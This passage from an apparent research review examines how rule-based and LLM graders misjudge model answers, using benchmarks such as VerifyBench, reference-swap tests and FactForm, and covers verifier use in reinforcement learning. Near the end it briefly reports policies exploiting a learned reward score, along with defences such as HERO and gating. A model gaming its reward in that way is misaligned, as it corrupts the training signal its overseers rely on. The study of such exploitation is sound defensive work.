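| GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |

The BERT-style grader's lead on passages may be partly an artefact of its training labels. Nemotron also supplied those labels, about a million in total, so the grader could have learned Nemotron's labelling patterns. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same data rose from 62.7% to 84.9% on SQuAD-v2, overtaking the 14-billion-parameter judge, which had not been trained on that data.

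Some of the losses from matching come from answers that the code cannot find, rather than from wording. *BERT-as-a-Judge* separates these cases from those in which the code found an answer but failed to match it. Llama-3 70B scored 30.4 points too low on mathematics, and 29.0 of those points came from answers that the code could not read, so a clearer format would help. Gemma-3 27B scored 28.7 points too low on passages, although the code could read virtually every answer. A clearer format would not help there, because the answers already followed the format but were too wordy for ROUGE-L. Since the 28.7 points are a net figure, at least 28.7% of all Gemma's responses on passages were correct but rejected.

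Accuracy can also make a useless grader look good. BLEURT, a trained similarity metric, matched the labels on 15.1% of responses to ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, but on 80.0% of responses to AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. A grader that rejected everything would produce this pattern, because most models get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, BLEURT scored 68.0%, the same as extraction and matching.

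### Language models as judges

Huang and colleagues tested model-based verifiers only on responses that math-verify had not accepted. On average, about 17% of these were correct, an estimate based on the precision of random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 51% of the correct ones with a precision of 84%. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for the task, accepted 86% with a precision of 90%. If 17% of the responses were correct, both verifiers had false-positive rates of only about 2%.

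On this sample, the judges wrongly rejected a far larger share of responses than they wrongly accepted. But the sample's correct answers are those a rule had missed, so they are harder to recognize than most. When Huang and colleagues let a small judge review the rule's rejections, recall over all responses rose by about three points and precision stayed above 98%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a judge that erred in the opposite direction. They compared it with a rule on 500 responses to MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

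| | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| LLM verifier | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

Gupta and Joshi list these percentages beside error rates from other studies, but they are shares of all 500 responses. The true error rates are higher because each is a share of only the correct responses or only the wrong ones. The LLM verifier accepted 168 wrong responses, so at most 332 responses were correct. The rule rejected 52 correct responses and the LLM verifier rejected 81, so their false-negative rates were at least 15.7% (52/332) and 24.4% (81/332). Because at least 81 responses were correct, at most 419 were wrong, and the LLM verifier's false-positive rate was at least 40.1% (168/419). If exactly half the responses were correct, the rule's false-negative rate would be 20.8%, and the LLM verifier's false-negative and false-positive rates would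 be 32.4% and 67.2%.

The LLM verifier's two error rates add up to at least 96%, no matter how many responses were correct. A coin toss would give 100%, so the verifier's verdicts carried almost no information about correctness.

That is a poor result for this verifier, but it may not apply to reference-guided graders. According to an appendix, the verifier receives the problem and the solution but no reference answer. In one example, the problem is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. The response miscopied the sum and ended in empty answer boxes, and the verifier accepted it. Shared wording can't explain this, because the response gave no answer. In the paper's example of a mistake by the rule, the rule rejected 0.028672 when the reference was 448/15625, which is the same number.

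Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting responses. They base this partly on Cai and colleagues' figures, so the conclusion is less secure for judges that have a reference. An exception in Gupta and Joshi's survey is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which in one test accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

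*VerifyBench*, the 2025 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, sorts its cases into four types of answer: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and strings. Its builders collected reasoning questions from 41 sources, sampled 2,000 for each type, and had 22 language models answer them. Llama-3.3-70B gave each response a provisional label, and the builders kept four responses per question, two marked correct and two marked incorrect. At least two people then labelled each question's responses, and another annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 2,000 cases, made up of one correct and one wrong response to each of 250 questions per type.

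| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Strings | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 85.6% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 66.95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% | 83.25% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 94.2% | 89.8% | 96.8% | 89.4% | 92.55% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 94.8% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 95.85% |

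A verifier that rejected every answer would score 50% in every column, so math-verify was barely useful on strings and multiple choice, which it wasn't designed for. The best judges got over 95% of all cases right, but they did worse on strings and expressions than on numbers.

*VerifyBench* also divides the strings into specific ones, such as names, and semantic ones, which a grader has to compare by meaning. The semantic group is the benchmark's closest thing to a test of wording. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.3% on specific strings and 85.3% on semantic ones. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 81.7% to 69.9%, and Qwen3-32B's from 93.6% to 90.4%. The percentages are consistent with 344 specific and 156 semantic cases. With so few cases, Qwen's drop could be chance, but the other two are probably real. The drops don't show that the judges relied on shared words, because semantic answers may also be longer,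 vaguer or harder to understand.

The benchmark's error analysis gives more direct evidence that an answer's appearance affects judges. Judges often rejected answers with several values when the order differed from the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy on such answers was 87.1%, compared with 94.8% for numbers overall. Judges also rejected unsimplified expressions that were equal to the reference but looked different. Counting shared words could produce the second mistake but not the first, since reordering leaves token F1 at 1.0. So a judge can be sensitive to surface form in ways an overlap score doesn't capture.

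Removing the reference from the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.25% to 75.0%. Eleven of the twelve models lost between 5.6 and 19 points. The exception was the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, which was below 50% both with and without the reference. The losses show that judges use the reference, but they don't show whether judges compare its meaning or its words. A grader that relied on matching alone would fall to 50% without a reference, but Qwen3-32B could judge most of these cases from its own knowledge, so its high score with the reference doesn't prove that it compares answers well.

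Another benchmark called *VerifyBench*, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, compares trained verifiers with general language models. It has 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered them all in responses averaging 4,553 tokens, which people trained in each subject then labelled. Their equivalence rule accepts "sodium chloride" for "NaCl", but rejects a response that works out the right result and then states a wrong final answer.

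Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall but not precision or the false-positive rate. Both can be calculated from the reported figures and the share of responses that are correct. They put this share at 45%, but their biology percentages fit 249 responses instead of about 1,000, and the overall averages imply that about 52% of the graded responses were correct. The ranges in the table cover both 45% and 52%. Every verifier received the full response and had a limit of either 8 or about 4,000 tokens for its verdict.

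| Verifier | Tokens for the verdict | Accuracy | False-negative rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I (trained) | 8 | 90.0% | 14.5% | 5–6% |
| general-verifier (trained) | 4,000 | 79.0% | 7.0% | 32–36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 84.1% | 8.5% | 22–24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,000 | 84.8% | 19.8% | 10–12% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,000 | 81.2% | 11.6% | 25–27% |
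| Qwen3-14B | 4,000 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 11–12% |

The implied precision is 92% to 95% for xVerify-8B-I and 77% to 81% for Qwen2.5-14B with short verdicts. Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict and general models inclusive. The xVerify models fit this pattern, rejecting over a third of correct mathematical answers, but general-verifier is an exception, with the highest false-positive rate in the table. In Huang and colleagues' earlier test, the same model accepted only about 2% of wrong responses. Different questions, responses and prompts may all have contributed to the difference. A developer who knew only the earlier result would have greatly underestimated the model's false-positive rate in Li and colleagues' test.

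The length of the verdict also affects how strictly a model grades. With more room to reason, Qwen2.5-14B became stricter and Qwen2.5-32B became more lenient. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy was about the same in both settings, although its false-negative rate more than doubled and its false-positive rate roughly halved.

The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are swapped between two of the paper's tables, so at least one table is wrong. The table above omits both models.

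### Hard cases chosen by disagreement

Good judges get most ordinary cases right, so benchmark builders look for cases on which judges disagree. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million responses from 18 open models and had five strong language models judge them. They kept the cases on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these for people to label, and removed unsuitable ones. Of the 1,000 responses that remained, 291 were correct and 709 were wrong.

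A grader could score 70.9% on this set by rejecting every response. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, less than math-verify's 76.0%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.7%, which means it made 453 errors. The set has only 291 correct responses to reject, so at least 162 of those errors were wrong responses it accepted, a false-positive rate of about 23% or more. In the paper's table, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B share the best result, 87.9%, though the accompanying text still gives an older figure of 72.4%.

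Scores on such a set aren't estimates of accuracy on real responses. In every case, either two or three of the five selecting judges were right, so their average accuracy had to be between 40% and 60%. When Yan and colleagues put those five judges on the leaderboard, they averaged 60.6%, presumably because a few verdicts changed between runs. Their scores are low because of how the cases were selected, which gives an advantage to a judge that took no part in the selection.

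Selection by disagreement also leaves out the mistakes that all the judges share. If all five accepted the same wrong answer because it repeated the reference's wording, the case never entered the hard set. Such shared mistakes may be common. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine frontier judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

VerifierBench has the same weakness. To build it, Liu, Liu and colleagues (*CompassVerifier*, 2025) started with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models to questions from 15 datasets. Three Qwen2.5 models judged each response, and the researchers discarded the cases on which all three agreed, treating them as trivial. This would have removed any wrong answer that all three accepted. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining cases several times with different prompts. Cases on which its verdicts agreed went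 into a training pool. People labelled the others, which supplied most of the test set.

The test set covers seven types of answer, including formulas, sequences and answers to questions with several parts. It excludes proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. About 7% of cases are labelled "invalid" rather than "correct" or "incorrect", because the response is truncated, endlessly repetitive or a refusal, or because the question is ambiguous or has a wrong reference. The separate label prevents faulty questions from being counted as grader mistakes.

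Annotators also had to explain their verdicts, and Liu and colleagues sorted the explanations into more than 30 recurring error patterns. One occurs when the question asks for a simplified expression and the response is equal to the reference but not simplified. Language models and mathematical software tend to wrongly accept it. Another occurs when the reference lists several acceptable answers, and a judge may reject a correct response because it gives only one of them. Either low overlap with the reference or a misunderstanding of what the reference means would lead to this second error.

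In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared verifiers on four benchmarks: Yan and colleagues' two sets, VerifierBench, and SCI-VerifyBench, which covers scientific questions. They took the scores of most rival verifiers from earlier publications.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.55% | 70.76% | 46.68% | 61.52% |
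| math-verify | 66.95% | 76.00% | 60.32% | 59.92% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 86.24% | 90.80% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.30% | 86.28% | 93.01% |
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60% | 91.90% | 89.70% | – |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompts | 96.30% | 90.29% | 86.76% | 90.77% |
| AutoVerifier (with GPT-5.4-Mini) | 96.75% | 92.43% | 89.92% | 93.11% |

AutoVerifier, Zhao and colleagues' own system, comes first in every column, but some of its leads over CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B are so small that the two are better regarded as tied. It leads by 0.15 points on VerifyBench, or three responses out of 2,000, and by 0.53 points on VerifyBench-Hard, where sampling error alone gives each score a margin of about 1.6 points. AutoVerifier's 92.43% on VerifyBench-Hard also isn't a whole number of cases out of 1,000, so its run probably left some out.

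The gap between exact match and every entry below math-verify in the table is far too large to be due to chance. Exact match scores 70.76% on the hard set, which is roughly what a verifier would score by rejecting every answer.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal errors caused by wording

None of these studies reports error rates by overlap with the reference, so none fills in the two-by-two table of correctness and overlap. Their accuracy figures can't fill it in either, because they combine false positives and false negatives. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, with 121 errors. It would have the same score whether all 121 were false positives (17% of the wrong responses accepted) or all were false negatives (42% of the correct responses rejected).

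Sorting results by answer type helps only a little in identifying surface overlap errors, because a judge that does worse on strings than on numbers may be misled by shared words or may lack the knowledge to recognize an alias. The mix of wrong answers also affects the results, as it did in the LoCoMo audit.

Researchers could calculate the missing figures without collecting new labels, because Yan and colleagues have published their questions, references, responses and labels. They could measure each response's overlap with its reference, sort the cases by overlap, and rerun a verifier on them.

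The overlap score would need to cover only the final answer, because many responses contain long reasoning. Some cells may be nearly empty, because the benchmark's builders didn't choose cases for their overlap. Reworded answers are most likely to be found among the strings, but the set has only 250 correct string answers. If 20% of those had low overlap, a false-negative rate of 10% among those 50 would rest on five rejections, with an interval from about 4% to 21%.

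## Finding out whether wording is the cause

A high error rate on correct answers with low overlap or wrong answers with high overlap doesn't prove that wording caused the errors. The judge may rely on its training data instead of the reference, the reference may omit a valid answer, or the code may fail to extract the answer from the response. The judge may also accept or reject too many responses regardless of wording. An evaluator needs to find the cause before changing the grader, because a stricter prompt can't fix an incomplete answer key.

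The most direct test is to reword the answer without changing its claim. Suppose a judge accepts "the magnetic pull of the Moon" as the chief cause of tides. "Lunar magnetism" makes the same false claim but shares no words with the reference. If the judge rejects it, the shared words probably explain why it accepted the first version. If it accepts this version too, the cause is probably something else.

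Rejected correct answers need another check because the judge may lack the information that two phrases mean the same thing. If it rejects "Samuel Clemens" when the reference is "Mark Twain", the evaluator can ask it separately whether these are the same person. If the judge answers no, it lacks that fact, but a yes points to wording as the cause, since the judge had the fact and didn't apply it in grading.

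### Faulty cases and unread answers

Errors in the test itself can look like bias in the judge. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik used 5,120 short answers in English, Hindi, Hinglish and Bengali to test whether a judge marks down answers that sound hesitant. A small pilot suggested a large penalty. After they repaired the templates and added quality checks, the judge was 99.8% accurate on single answers, with no meaningful difference between hesitant and assertive ones. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit cut one model's deliberately wrong answers to a few words, which produced a spurious 32-point difference between Turkish and English. An evaluator should therefore read the misgraded cases in full before interpreting an overlap gap.

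To test for extraction errors, the evaluator can resubmit the answer alone in the format the code expects. If the verdict changes, the code probably misread the original response. Lelièvre and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rescore multiple-choice responses that their code couldn't read. Some groups of recovered answers were correct about as often as the answers the code could read, but others were mostly wrong. Evaluators therefore need to score unread answers rather than assume they are all right or all wrong.

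### Leniency and strictness

A lenient judge accepts too many wrong answers whatever their wording, so its overlap gap may be small. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test in which 14 language models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and most of the models accepted nearly all of it. Some judges even accept responses with no content, which share no wording with the reference answer.

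*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exam cases, includes controls that can show whether wording is causing grading errors. For each case, it also has the judge grade the reference solution, the reference solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives high marks to another case's solution is probably rewarding fluent legal writing, because that solution answers a different question.

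The prompt can change the direction of a judge's errors with little effect on accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers as accurate or inaccurate. They made 406 errors with a basic prompt, 81.3% of them lenient, and 475 errors with a long prompt that included examples, 52.4% of them lenient. Strict errors therefore rose from about 76 to 226, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 96.0%. An evaluator who suspects leniency can run a lenient and a strict prompt and check whether the overlap gap remains under both.

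A judge can also be strict because its standard for a match differs from the equivalence rule. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a judge disagreed with the checked labels 14 times, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct response. Agreement rose when the researchers counted year-only answers as incorrect, so some of the disagreements were about the required level of detail.

### Replacing the reference to test for belief

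A judge's *belief* about a question is the answer it gives without seeing a reference. To test whether belief affects grading, *Judging Against the Reference* replaces the reference with a different answer. For example, if the question is who played the Elephant Man in the film, it changes the reference from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson. GPT-4o wrote a response giving each answer, and the judges graded both responses under both references. Because the test defines correctness as agreement with the reference, a judge given the new reference should accept the Dwayne Johnson response and reject the John Hurt one.

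The researchers tested 13 judges on about 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA (questions about famous and obscure entities) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Random swaps used another answer of the same type from the dataset. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might give. The researchers checked the swaps and responses by hand.

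Random swaps on SciQ caused the largest losses, and 11 of the 13 judges scored below 60% with the new reference. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why, because different ways of grading can produce the same score. The table shows four idealized graders, assuming that each language model would give the old answer without a reference.

| How the grader decides | Response with the new answer | Response with the old answer | Accuracy with the new reference |
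|---|---|---|---|
| Counts words shared with the reference | accepts | rejects | 100% |
| Uses only its own belief | rejects | accepts | 0% |
| Accepts if reference and belief both match | rejects | rejects | 50% |
| Accepts if either one matches | accepts | accepts | 50% |

The next table gives the results for six of the real judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted the two kinds of response when it had the new reference.

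| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, new reference | New answer accepted | Old answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning variant | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning variant | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
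| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B rejected most responses, whether they gave the old answer or the new one, as a judge would if it required the reference and its belief to agree. The smaller reasoning model accepted most responses of both kinds. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the old answer more often than the new one, so it often put its belief above the reference. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference. The paper's detailed figures don't always match its overall accuracies (for GPT-4o with the original reference, they average 97.0%, not 98.5%), but the differences are far smaller than the drops in accuracy.

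Plausible swaps did less damage. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to 77.1%, and it accepted 60.5% of the responses that matched the new reference. Swapping in a famous person's name caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one, perhaps because a judge model has enough information about someone like Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the Elephant Man. Losses were smaller on questions about fast-changing facts. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 57.2% on SciQ with random swaps, well above the 72-billion-parameter version.

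In another test, the new reference was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given. Accuracy was nearly the same with both references, which the researchers take as evidence that conflict with belief causes the failures. But in this test the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always followed its belief should have done worse with the original. The judges may have held these wrong beliefs weakly, or recognized the right answer when they saw it, so the strength of a belief seems to matter as well as its content.

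### What the swaps show about wording

The responses that matched the new reference nearly always repeated its words, so a grader that only counted shared words would have accepted them. On SciQ, GPT-4o rejected 86% of them. Shared words were therefore not enough to make it accept an answer that contradicted a strong belief.

Wording may still have an effect. The test can't measure how often judges reject responses that match the reference in meaning but not in words, because it didn't include any. Shared words may also matter more when a judge has no strong prior about the answer. GPT-5's 95.3% doesn't rule out word matching, because a simple containment rule would probably score just as high.

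Adding reworded responses would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the new reference for the tides question is "the gravitational pull of the Sun", and the judge grades two responses, that same phrase and "solar gravity". A judge that relies on its own answer to the question rejects both, one that matches words accepts only the first, and one that compares meanings accepts both.

The researchers also tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the reference changed. The averages weight the four datasets equally.

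| Prompt | SciQ, random swaps | Average, random swaps | Average, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 65.4 | 41.1 | 5.7 |

None of the prompts removed the problem. Telling the judge to use only the reference reduced the loss on random swaps by about a third. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but made random swaps on SciQ much worse. The loss there was 66.2 points, so accuracy was at most 33.8%, which is less than GPT-4o would score by rejecting every answer. GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 32% of the old answers, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt.

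The researchers read 50 explanations from cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge overrode the reference with its own knowledge. For example, when the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was "Bing Russell", one judge rejected a matching response because the answer should be Shere Khan. Explanations can also expose right verdicts reached for bad reasons, which is why *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges on their stated reasons. But a stated reason may not be the real cause of a verdict, so it is more useful for choosing the next test than for settling whether wording is the cause.

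### Correct answers that the reference omits

A judge that rejects a true answer may be following its instructions if the answer differs in meaning from every reference. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues had people label answers to factual questions, and 141 were clearly correct or incorrect. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. The researchers audited 60 answers and found ten correct ones that exact match had rejected even though they meant the same as a reference. Wording explains those ten rejections, but the reference lists were partly wrong for 11 of the 52 questions audited.

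These one-sided errors also affected the researchers' choice of a method for estimating how likely each answer was to be correct, because they used the labels to choose it. The methods that looked best with exact-match labels did worse than the model's own stated confidence when judged by human labels. On new questions, the difference was too small to be certain.

Feng and colleagues tested whether retrieved facts would help a judge, using 26 EVOUNA answers that were labelled incorrect but that their annotators judged true. Judges that had only the references gave these answers an average score of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Retrieved facts can include aliases, which also help with wording, so the higher scores don't prove that the references were incomplete. A person still has to decide whether the response means the same as any reference.

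The grader that Feng and colleagues propose, FactForm, makes these decisions separately:

1. A language model writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and summarizes the results in a short note. It doesn't see the response, so the response can't influence the evidence.
2. The judge records whether the response commits to one answer and how that answer relates to the references.
3. If the answer matches a reference, it gets full credit.
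4. Otherwise the judge checks it against the note, and uses its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't settle the matter.
5. The judge checks for false statements about what the question asks, and a program converts its choices into a score. The judge's own estimate that the answer is correct counts for 10% of the final score.

The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new EVOUNA answers and had people check 400 of them against the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA are true. FactForm's balanced error, the average of its errors on correct and wrong answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best reference-based judge. It withheld less credit from correct answers (0.082 against 0.198) but gave more credit to wrong ones (0.073 against 0.027).

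The gain came from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, where FactForm's balanced error was 0.156 and the reference-based judges' errors were between 0.316 and 0.346. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244.

Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still lower than the reference-based judges'. Knowledge that makes a judge override a false reference can therefore also help it accept true answers that a reference omits. The result may depend on the model, since FactForm had no advantage in balanced error when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer as a reference-based judge.

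### Judging with and without a reference

Removing the reference, as *VerifyBench* did, shows how much a judge depends on it. The result is more informative if the evaluator also knows which questions the judge can answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark after correcting its references. Experts then labelled 1,200 responses from six language models, five of which also served as judges. The table shows the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the experts and each of two judges that graded one response at a time.

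| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it answered correctly | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer when they had no expert's reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) similarly found that models could grade questions they had answered wrongly once they had a reference. A test of wording should therefore include questions the judge can't answer, so its own knowledge doesn't hide a reliance on shared words.

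Krumdick and colleagues also edited the expert references to change the final answer while keeping the style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa fell from 0.69 with the expert references to 0.21 with the edited ones, below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. Judges given the edited references rejected many correct responses. A grader that counted shared words would probably have given similar scores with either version, so these judges relied at least partly on content. Correct references written by GPT-4o gave a kappa of 0.61, which suggests that the reference's wording mattered less than its accuracy.

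Judges are often too generous without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings cluster near the top of the scale because most responses look strong in isolation. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers in three languages. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements on a subset of the answers.

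A large improvement from adding a reference can come partly from shared words. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. The paper attributes part of the reference's advantage to correct answers that repeat it. An evaluator can estimate the size of this part by comparing verdicts with and without the reference on reworded correct answers. If the reference helps only when the response repeats its words, the judge is probably matching words.

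### From error patterns to causes

A grader's errors can have several causes, so finding one doesn't rule out the others. The table lists the likely cause of each pattern and a test that could confirm it.

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Misgraded cases are truncated, ambiguous or mislabelled | Faulty test cases | Repair and relabel them, then rerun the grader |
| The verdict changes when the bare answer is in the required format | Failure to extract the answer | Compare the extracted text with the full response |
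| Accepts wrong answers about equally often at high and low overlap | General leniency | Submit another question's reference as the response, then try a stricter prompt |
| Rejects correct answers about equally often at high and low overlap | Strictness, or belief that contradicts the reference | Ask the judge the question without a reference |
| Rejects responses that repeat a swapped reference | The judge's own belief | Repeat the test on questions that the judge can't answer |
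| Rejects true answers that differ in meaning from every reference | Incomplete reference | Add the missing answer to the reference list in different words |
| Rejects an alias and doesn't know that it means the same as the reference | Missing knowledge | Use rewrites that need no outside facts |
| Rejects a rewrite that it recognizes as equivalent when asked separately | Reliance on wording | Vary the overlap while keeping the meaning and format fixed |
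| Accepts a wrong claim only when it shares the reference's words | Reliance on wording | Replace the shared words one at a time to find which ones matter |

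## Repairing the grader and deciding whether to use it as a reward

Most repairs make a grader accept more responses or fewer, so lowering its false positive rate tends to raise its false negative rate, and vice versa. An evaluator should therefore measure both rates before and after any repair.

### Accepting more correct answers

The simplest repair for rejected rewordings is to add them to the list of references, but this can create false positives. Suppose a grader accepts any response with a token F1 of at least 0.5, and its only reference for the tides question is "the gravitational pull of the Moon". The wrong answer "lunar magnetism" scores 0. If the evaluator adds "lunar gravity" to the list, "lunar magnetism" shares one of its two words with the new reference and scores 0.5, so the grader accepts it. Exact match avoids this problem, but the list must then include every acceptable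 wording.

Adding more references may not improve training much. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. But that paper's method rewards the policy according to the probability it gives the reference, without using a grader, so the result may not apply to graders.

A more flexible repair is to consult a language model whenever a rule rejects a response. Xu and colleagues built TinyV for this purpose. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 labelled answers, half of them correct, and let it overturn rejections by Prime Verifier. It never reviews an acceptance, so the combined grader can't have a higher false-negative rate than the rule, or a lower false-positive rate. If the model accepts a share a of the correct responses that the rule rejected, and a share b of the wrong ones,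 the combined rates are

FNR = FNR of the rule × (1 − a)

FPR = FPR of the rule + (1 − FPR of the rule) × b.

For example, a rule might reject 20% of correct responses and accept no wrong ones. With a = 80% and b = 5%, its false-negative rate falls from 20% to 4% and its false-positive rate rises from 0% to 5%.

Xu and colleagues trained two policies on 5,000 problems, using Prime Verifier either alone or combined with TinyV. Adding TinyV raised the policies' average accuracy across four benchmarks by 2.6 and 2.8 points and required about 6% more computation during training. The table separates HardVerify-Math, their set of questions whose answers are hard to verify, from the other three benchmarks.

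| Policy | Benchmark | Rule alone | Rule and TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | average of the other three | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math. The 1.6-point gain in the last row amounts to about four more correct answers on AMC, a set of competition problems. But Prime Verifier also scored the three other benchmarks, so those scores would miss any improvement the policy expressed in a form the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's own false-positive rate.

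Other results suggest similarly modest gains. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues' combination of a rule and a model added 2.3 points to the trained policy's score and increased training time by 25.7%. The trained verifier xVerify, which classifies answers far more accurately than math-verify, added only 0.8 points when it replaced math-verify as the reward.

A developer could also drop the questions that a rule can't grade. Xu and colleagues compared their training set with 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy to check. With Prime Verifier as the reward for both sets, the policies trained on the DeepScaleR problems scored 5.6 and 6.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math. The two sets differ in other ways, so leaving out answers that are hard to verify may not explain the whole loss.

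### Keeping wrong answers out

A learned score can distinguish between responses that a rule judges the same, but a policy may learn to exploit the score. HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), a training method from 2025, uses the rule's verdict to place the reward in a low or high range, and a reward model's score moves it only within that range. A fluent wrong answer that the rule rejects therefore can't score higher than an answer the rule accepts. HERO doesn't correct the rule's errors, so "lunar gravity" stays in the low range if the rule rejects it, and a wrong answer stays in the high range if the rule accepts it.

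Some evidence suggests that limiting a learned score in this way prevents exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), which used a process reward model, which scores steps of reasoning. When the reward model's score was the whole reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. Consulting the reward model only when every response to a question had failed avoided this exploitation.

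Another approach is to train the grader on the mistakes that graders make. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier this way, using adversarial examples they created from recurring error patterns they had found. Its benchmark accuracies don't show how much this changed each error rate.

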